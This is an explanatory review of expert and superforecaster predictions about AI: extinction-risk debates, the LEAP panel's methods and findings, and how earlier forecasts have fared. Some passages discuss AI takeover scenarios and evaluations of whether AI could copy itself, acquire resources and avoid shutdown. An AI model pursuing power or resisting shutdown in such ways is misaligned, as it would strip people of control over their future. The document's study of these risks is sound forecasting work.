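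Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main problem. In a final survey, each side's summary of its opponents' best arguments mostly matched what the opponents had written themselves. Both sides listed the sceptics' arguments that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theory. Both also listed the concerned group's arguments that AI is advancing quickly, that alignment is hard, and that competition makes developers careless. But one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. Lifland and Soares had made the same point against Carlsmith's six premises, so the sceptics may have missed something that matters a great deal to the other side.

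### What would change their minds

The participants spent much of their time looking for "cruxes", meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change someone's estimate for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants made forecasts on the 33 most promising.

A good crux has to be reasonably likely to change a belief as well as able to change it a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a reassuring result, which would lower the estimate to 6.2%. If the reassuring result does not come, the estimate has to rise to 29.7%, because the two possibilities must average out to what the person believes now:

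0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%.

The same arithmetic limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can think there is at most a 10% chance that they will ever raise their estimate to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. If they think the change is more likely than that, their estimate should already be higher.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics worry more, because they wanted real demonstrations instead of theory, while years of progress without one would make the concerned group worry less. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, in expectation, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Judging by the laboratory tests in the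 International AI Safety Report 2026, the evidence was mixed by late 2025.

Beyond that question, the two sides mostly had different cruxes. The concerned participants' strongest cruxes were about alignment and whether research on it succeeds, while the sceptics' were about new lethal technologies and AI seeking power in harmful ways. Another strong crux for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds. AI's near-term economic effects and its progress in many specific abilities were weak cruxes, so rapid progress by itself would probably not make the two sides agree.

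### The next thousand years

The two sides largely agreed on how broad AI's abilities would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave an 88% chance.

The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future and hold at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics argued that an AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people. The answers show how long the sceptics expected people to stay in charge of very capable machines, but they are not specifically forecasts of takeover, because humanity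 might hand over its power willingly.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand-year horizon. The organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, misaligned AI halving the human population, and AI reducing people's average well-being below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' median probability that at least one of these would happen was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. The sceptics spread this risk fairly evenly over the millennium, while the concerned group placed most of it before 2100.

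This might mean that the two sides differ mainly about timing, but the question changed both the period and the list of outcomes, and either change could have brought the answers closer together. The agreement may also partly reflect shared ignorance, since nobody has experience of forecasting a thousand years ahead and people with little evidence often choose middling numbers.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement about this century to four expectations: how soon AI will far surpass people at everything relevant, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond. They found that different starting points underlay these expectations. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large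 mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader who commented on the institute's summary put this down to the position each side was defending, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain it at length, while a sceptic can point out that it has never happened. Another reader agreed that this was probably the reason, but still took the sceptics' reaction as a strong sign that the arguments are poor, because they had failed to persuade smart people chosen for their good forecasting records. Both have a point, but those records come mostly from questions about the next two years, where assuming slow change usually works. They are much weaker evidence of whether it works for a technology that both sides expect to outperform people at nearly all economically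 useful thinking.

### Takeovers that most people survive

"A collapse from which humanity never recovers" meant that, for at least a million years, either the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million.

One reader objected that most AI takeovers would not meet the project's definition of existential catastrophe, because an economy run by AI systems would probably grow enormously and the AIs might keep many people alive. The AIs could kill hundreds of millions while seizing power and leave the survivors a tiny share of the world's resources, or they could acquire legal rights and gradually buy up everything without killing anyone. Humanity would have lost control of its future in both cases, but the project would count neither as an existential catastrophe. The reader guessed that the definition covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes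 he expected. Someone who shares that view and answers 5% to the project's question would therefore put the chance of existential catastrophe in the broader sense at 20%.

The organisers had considered a broader definition, but could not find a satisfactory test for outcomes like permanent dystopia. Their advisers from the worried side thought that extinction and collapse covered enough of the danger. The tournament's threshold for extinction had been even stricter. Grilo pointed out that reducing humanity to 5,000 people means killing 99.99994% of it, and he suspected that many forecasters had been thinking of losses between 99% and 99.99%.

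The organisers also asked the 22 participants about a less extreme outcome, whether AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. Rosenberg and colleagues describe these forecasts as closer than those about existential catastrophe, which is true of the ratio, since the concerned group's answer was 32 times the sceptics' here and about 170 times on the original question. But the gap in percentage points widened from 20 to 31. The sceptics clearly found mass death more plausible than extinction, but the two sides were not disagreeing about whether a few communities would survive.

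The answers about mass deaths only partly address the objection, because they also exclude a takeover that spared most people. One of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so after moving some probability from existential catastrophe to takeover. That person's answer to the project's main question made it look as if they had become less worried about AI.

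## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Most surveys of experts question each person only once. When a later survey gets different answers, nobody can tell whether experts changed their minds or different experts replied. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids this problem by surveying the same people about once a month. The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run both the 2022 tournament and the debate between sceptics and worried participants, started the panel in June 2025 and plans to continue it for at least three years.

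### Who is on the panel

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) wanted *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* to include the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They listed highly cited computer scientists, leading economists, staff at major AI companies, and researchers at institutions that work on AI policy. Of the about 4,000 people listed, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. Others joined the panel in different ways, such as through recommendations from people already invited.

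By autumn 2025 the panel had 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 from industry and 68 economists. It also had 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had worked hard in the institute's earlier studies.

Experts earn about $167 per survey, and the organisers give prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. Each survey has five or six questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

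As in other surveys, the people who agreed to take part differed from those who didn't. Among participating experts, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of participants. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups and less to those from overrepresented ones, which hardly changed the results. But weighting can't correct for any difference in views between the laboratory employees who joined and those who declined, and nobody knows whether there is one.

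Some experts also drop out of the panel. The number who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first and second surveys, but only by another 4% between the second and third.

### What repeated questions can show

The main advantage of a panel is that researchers can compare each person's answers over time. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) couldn't do this for most respondents, so some of the change in answers since 2022 may have come from new respondents.

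LEAP's questions cover events as early as the end of 2025 and as late as 2100. Once enough of the early questions have answers, the organisers can identify the most accurate forecasters and see what they expect later in the century. The organisers won't know for decades whether those forecasters' skill carries over to such distant questions.

However, taking part may change the participants' opinions. They spend 44 minutes a month making numerical forecasts, which most AI experts do not do, and they can compare their forecasts with the group's results. After a year or two, their opinions may be more carefully considered than their colleagues', but also less typical of AI experts.

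### How large AI's effect will be

The panel uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact on society. Panelists divide 100% among the scale's levels according to how likely they think AI is to be at each one in 2040. The table shows the average answers from April and May 2026.

| Level | Comparable technology | Experts | Superforecasters |
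|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower: technology of the decade, or less | Credit cards | 30% | About 35% |
| 8: technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9: technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10: technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Level 8 roughly matches what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone called transformative AI, and level 9 matches their radically transformative AI. On average, then, experts see a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity within 14 years, and a 35% chance that it will matter at least as much as agriculture.

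The Forecasting Research Institute had asked the same question in summer 2025, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. To compare their answers, the institute calculated each person's expected level by multiplying each level by the probability they gave it and adding the results. Someone who splits the probability equally between levels 7 and 9 has an expected level of 8, the same as someone who is certain of level 8.

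The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the two groups halved in nine months. In the 2022 tournament, months of argument had barely narrowed the gap on extinction, although extinction risk is harder to learn about from the news.

The averages rose slightly, but some individuals' forecasts changed much more. After watching the same nine months of progress in AI, about 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a whole level, while 11% lowered theirs by as much. A one-time survey in 2026 would have shown the slightly higher average but not these individual changes.

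The scale measures how much AI matters, not whether its effect is good or who is in charge. An AI that cured most diseases and an AI that ruled the world could both reach level 10, so the 11% is not an estimate of how likely a takeover is. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

### How much work AI will be able to do

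The panel's most direct question about the scope of AI's abilities concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

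The median expert's answer was 80%. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

It is easy to read these answers as an even chance of AGI by 2050, but that leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Using the experts' medians as if they came from one person,

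P(AGI by 2050) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%,

P(AGI by 2065) = 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%.

The overall forecast therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s, about a decade after ESPAI's 2047 date for machines that can do every task, even though ESPAI's respondents answered more than two years earlier and their milestone included physical work. But LEAP's definition refers to occupations, and ESPAI also got much later dates when it asked about occupations instead of tasks. Requiring a majority of the panel to agree could also add some years, since experts may still dispute whether AGI exists after it does.

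Panelists expected AI to handle fairly long software tasks much sooner than they expected AGI. They forecast when a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. On these forecasts, most of the wait for AGI comes after AI reaches that level.

Scope also includes the areas of life in which people use AI. In 2025 the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The median expert also expected the share of adults who use AI every day for companionship or emotional support to rise from 6% at the time to 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040.

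Individual forecasts differed greatly. For working hours, a quarter of experts said 9% or less and another quarter said 30% or more. Panelists also gave a range around their own best guess, which allowed Murphy and colleagues to separate two kinds of variation:

total variation = average uncertainty within each forecast + disagreement between forecasters.

Across the panel's first three surveys, about half the variation in answers came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from individual experts' uncertainty, shown by the width of the ranges they each gave. So even if we knew which expert to trust, that expert would still be quite unsure.

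### Forecasts about AI research

The November and December 2025 survey was about the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the main results. The questions covered the mechanism indirectly, through things that would probably change if AI took over much of the work of AI research.

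One of them concerned a benchmark of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 33% of the problems by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. This fits Todd's (2026) finding, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, that both experts and superforecasters expected too little progress.

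The median expert gave an even chance that, by the end of 2032, three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth at least $10 billion. The median superforecaster gave the same chance by the end of 2033. Such companies would presumably leave nearly all their work to AI or contractors. Experts also expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts in 2030, which would give AI developers far more computing power for experiments.

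These forecasts are compatible with an intelligence explosion but are little evidence of how likely one is. Many of the researchers Field interviewed expected AI to run experiments well before it had good research ideas. A panelist with that view could give high answers to all three questions and still expect people to direct AI research for decades.

### The scenario question and a reporting error

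In the first survey, panelists read descriptions of three possible states of AI at the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do nearly all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
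- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into months or days.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone uses it for that.

The founding paper originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. Murphy and colleagues contrasted the 23% with the predictions of company leaders who expected superhuman AI within a few years. But the survey had asked experts to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario, not how probable each scenario was. According to Bouchard, who noticed the problem, the question began "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose".

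A vote share and a probability can be very different. A candidate whom everyone expects to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win. For the panel's question, a forecaster's expected vote share is

P(rapid) × share choosing "rapid" if it is + P(not rapid) × share choosing "rapid" if it isn't.

Suppose Erik thinks there is only a 5% chance that progress will be rapid. If it is, he expects every panelist to recognise it. If it isn't, he thinks a fifth of them will be so impressed by AI that they choose "rapid" anyway. Farah thinks there is a 30% chance of rapid progress. She expects 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and none to choose it otherwise. Their expected vote shares are

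Erik: 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 20% = 24%,

Farah: 0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 0% = 24%.

Both answer 24%, although Farah thinks rapid progress is six times as likely as Erik does. 24% is also the best answer for both under the institute's scoring rule, which penalises the square of the error. But if they gave the vote share they thought most likely, Erik would answer 20% and Farah 0%.

Probably few panelists worked this out. titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the question was three and a half pages long, most of it scenario descriptions. If the paper itself confused vote shares with probabilities, some respondents probably did too, and at least one superforecaster admitted that he had. The 23% therefore probably mixes answers to different questions.

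The institute accepted the criticism and had changed the wording by early December 2025. The corrected version of *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the project, reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute still defends the design of the question because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, which would make a direct forecast hard to score, while anyone can count votes. titotal accepts this as a reason to ask about the vote but recommends asking for the probability as well.

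The 23% still has some use despite the error. If panelists expected a nearly unanimous vote, the average vote share they forecast would be close to their average probability. But they had reason to expect a split. In his reply to Bouchard, Murphy mentioned that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025, which others found absurd. When an event seems unlikely, mistaken votes for it will usually raise the expected share above the probability, so the panelists' average probability may well be lower than 23%.

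*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is a later study that offers a rough check on the 23% figure. It also used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, but participants gave the probability that an expert panel would choose each one. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14.0% on average, the moderate one 47.4% and the slow one 38.6%. Superforecasters gave the rapid one 12.6%. These figures for the rapid scenario may differ from 23% because the question was different or because the participants were. The panel's AGI question also depends on a future vote, but its answers are probabilities that a majority will vote a certain way.

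Bouchard's original complaint was that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. A respondent who expected AI to stagnate had to choose it, and seeing it labelled "slow" may have led others to expect more. Murphy replied that panelists only had to pick the best match, so "slow" included anything slower. That makes the answers logically valid, but the label may still have influenced them. The complaint is still partly fair for household robots, because forecasters on the website Metaculus didn't expect reliable ones until 2032. It is much weaker for software. By May 2026, METR had measured a model that succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours, and such a model may be close to completing half of day-long tasks.

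### Economic growth under rapid progress

Karger and colleagues used the scenarios to survey experts on how much AI would change the American economy if it became very capable. They contacted 4,866 experts between October 2025 and February 2026. Only 147 completed the survey, which took eight hours on average, and the final sample included 69 economists. These economists were younger and had published less often than those invited. Two-thirds of them worked on growth and technology or were well known in the profession generally, and the rest specialised in AI.

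The table gives the median forecasts of annual growth in the late 2040s. "AI experts" here means people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy.

| Group | With no assumption about AI | If progress is rapid by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth over the past five years averaged about 2.4%, so economists expected hardly any acceleration overall. Even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030, they expected growth to be below the 1951 to 1973 average of about 4%. That growth would still make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than in their overall forecast.

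They expected larger changes in employment. Under rapid progress, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that decline, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI and the rest to causes such as an ageing population.

The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow diffusion. They compared AI to electricity and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument. It is strong for AI that helps people do their work, but weaker for the rapid scenario, where AI could help to install and manage itself. Some respondents may have nominally accepted the scenario while still picturing an economy much like today's. Others may have imagined it fully and concluded that regulation, energy shortages or social unrest would limit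 growth.

The economists were also very unsure about growth in this scenario. The median economist thought there was a one-in-ten chance that it would exceed 7% a year and the same chance that it would be below 1%. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive. The sceptics and worried participants in the 2023 debate had likewise agreed about AI's eventual abilities but disagreed about the consequences.

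LEAP asked its panel about growth in June and July 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median forecast of 5% growth for advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. This forecast is higher than the economists' 3.5%, but it covers more countries and comes from a broader group of experts, so the difference doesn't show that economists have changed their minds.

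In the same survey, experts expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. They expected almost no change in the average rating that people around the world give their own lives, which has barely moved in over a decade.

### Deaths caused by AI

In May and June 2026 the panel considered the worst outcomes, mainly whether AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute published the experts' median forecasts assuming slow and assuming rapid AI progress by 2030. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the forecasts made without any assumption about progress.

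| Assumption about AI by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

In the panel's forecasts, rapid progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely by 2050 or 2100, and about twelve times as likely by 2030. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

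To get an overall probability from forecasts like these, one has to weight each scenario by how likely it is. Suppose a panelist gives slow progress 40%, moderate progress 45% and rapid progress 15%. She accepts the medians for slow and rapid progress and puts the risk under moderate progress at 4%, a number made up for this example. Her overall probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is

0.40 × 2% + 0.45 × 4% + 0.15 × 10% = 4.1%.

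A year later, impressed by new models, she changes the weights to 10%, 40% and 50%. The result is now

0.10 × 2% + 0.40 × 4% + 0.50 × 10% = 6.8%.

She looks more worried about AI, although she thinks each kind of AI is exactly as dangerous as before. The panel could distinguish this kind of change from a change of mind about the danger itself by repeating the questions about each scenario in later surveys.

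The experts' 5% for 2100 is less than half of the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament for a catastrophe of the same size. LEAP's experts are a different group that includes many economists and policy researchers, and the organisers weight the sample, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

The panel considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Panelists most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

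Like other forecasts based on deaths, these figures don't measure the probability of takeover. They also leave out cases in which some people use AI to control others. The median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, at least four of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, compared with two now.

In September 2026 the institute also began publishing forecasts from AI models, on a dashboard with separate questions on human disempowerment and mass death. The median forecast from four leading models was a 12.3% chance of mass death by 2100, more than twice the experts' figure. One AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark that July, but for both AI models and people, a good score on questions that resolve soon is little evidence of accuracy about 2100.

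## How earlier expert forecasts have turned out

Enough forecast dates have now passed to show that both experts and superforecasters have underestimated AI's abilities in recent years, though not on every question. They gave low probabilities to many things that then happened. A single such surprise would be weak evidence of poor forecasting, because something with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

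### The 2022 tournament

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored its 2022 tournament on extinction risks, using the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by then. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome on four AI questions.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
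| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' forecasts about 1 in 500. But all four depended on language models improving quickly, so anyone who misjudged that would probably have missed on every question. The misses in the table are therefore closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, and the experts made a smaller version of the same mistake.

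An earlier contest had a similar result. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores. The actual scores on tests such as MATH were far higher than most experts and superforecasters had thought likely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers did better by the second year, while superforecasters still guessed too low.

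Across all 38 questions in the 2022 tournament, however, superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering in their own fields. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made their forecasts worse on AI but better on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

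Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or about unlikely events that didn't happen. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did no better than the rule that extended the trend.

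### A Millennium Prize Problem

In August and September 2025, the organisers of LEAP, a monthly expert panel, asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. These are famous mathematical questions, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more.

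About 14 months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six problems. He had found it with the company's AI model Claude and written it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A straight line between the median expert's answers for 2030 and 2040 reaches even odds in about 2038. But that includes time for the Clay Institute to recognise a solution as well as time to find one. Murphy and colleagues count the answer as "yes" only if the institute credibly reports that AI found a solution, or that people found one and testify to substantial help from AI. In the second case, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably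 not achievable without AI. Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude far outpaced him near the end, so the panel's test shouldn't be hard to pass.

The timing is more of an obstacle. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules. A solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. A solution could therefore count by the end of 2027 only if it was published by the end of 2025. If a journal publishes the Riemann proof in early 2027, the Clay Institute could recognise it in 2029 at the earliest. Recognition took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of the original seven problems solved before the panel's survey.

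So the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", and people who gave it a low probability will score well even if they did so because of the rules rather than doubts about AI. Mayland, for example, gave 2% for 2027 because of the waiting period, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

The panelists' written reasons show more clearly what they thought AI could not do. Many with low forecasts argued that the problems required deep conceptual breakthroughs, or that language models would need entirely new architectures to solve them. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems. The Riemann proof is strong evidence against these claims. Many panelists with high forecasts relied on a statement by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving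 one of the problems. They were right about AI, but their reasoning rested partly on Google DeepMind's progress, and the Riemann proof came from another company.

### The milestones from 2023

The same proof makes two forecasts in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* look far too late. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by 2050, and of proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal by 2045. A mathematician guided Claude, but that explains little of gaps as large as 24 and 19 years.

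The research milestones are harder to check. Respondents gave AI an even chance of replicating a machine-learning paper by 2035 and of researching and writing a good one by 2042. By the end of 2025, AI had passed the human expert baseline on a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. But when the nonprofit METR asked models in 2026 to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing a test is only one part of research, so that result doesn't show whether AI can write a good paper.

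Checking long-range forecasts after only three years also makes them look more cautious than they are. If a forecast gives a milestone an even chance of arriving by 2045, we can already tell if it came early, but we can't tell if it is late until 2045 has passed. Most of the survey's milestones had at least an even chance of arriving within ten years, and some of those forecasts may yet prove too optimistic. Anyone who checks in 2026 will mostly find forecasts that were too cautious, even if the survey as a whole was well judged.

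Older forecasts show less of a pattern. Most of the computer scientists in Michie's 1972 poll were right that human-level machines were at least 50 years away, though a minority expected them sooner. In 2016, researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2025. That did not happen, which is consistent with their forecast. Some old forecasts, such as those from 2018 about AI's share of paid tasks, can't be scored.

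### Forecasts for 2025

Short-range forecasts that can all be checked on the same date avoid this problem, because they can turn out too high as easily as too low. Around the start of 2025, the publication AI Digest asked people to predict several measures of AI progress for the end of that year, and 421 took part. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the results.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
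|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
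| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and somewhat too high on one. The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, and the organisers later updated the figures that respondents saw. The largest errors were outside the benchmarks. Forecasters expected about half the revenue that the three companies reached and about three times the actual level of public concern.

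These forecasters were not typical experts. Although 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their success at forecasting benchmark scores is some evidence that people who expect fast progress judge the near future well. But within the survey, those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, and people who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree about how much those scores matter.

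The LEAP panel's experts were more cautious about FrontierMath. In 2025 their median forecast was a score of 75% by 2030, but the best score reached 88% in 2026, according to the United Nations panel.

### Task length in 2026

LEAP's forecasts for METR's main benchmark also look too low. When the panel's survey opened in April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took a skilled person 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

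METR soon had too few long tasks to measure the best models. That same day, it began warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a new set with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

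Faisal gives no success rate for the working-week figure, so it isn't directly comparable with the panel's forecast for 80% success. But if the figure at 80% kept doubling every 3.6 months after early May, by the end of December it would reach

3.1 hours × 2^(7.7 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 14 hours,

about four times what the median expert expected.

People who follow the benchmark closely have also struggled to predict it. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, predicted in January 2026 that the longest tasks AI could complete with 50% success would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra then raised her guess to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). If the working-week figure (about 40 hours) is for 50% success, her first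 forecast was too low and her second now looks too high.

A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

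### Test scores and real work

A forecast can underestimate AI's performance on a benchmark and still overestimate how well it does everyday work. Computers can score METR's original tasks, which have clear goals, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to judge. METR reports that AI does substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap with figures from OpenAI and Google about tasks inside the two companies. Naam estimates that at 80% success, METR's benchmark would give the same models task lengths 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. According to Faisal's summary, the internal figures are about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If these figures are right, even the panel's forecast of 3.4 hours was far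 too high for what AI can reliably do at work.

However, the comparison may be unfair to the models. If a quarter of the tasks that employees give an AI are impossible, perhaps because it lacks necessary information, no model could succeed 80% of the time overall. Even a very capable model could then get a very low score. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument.

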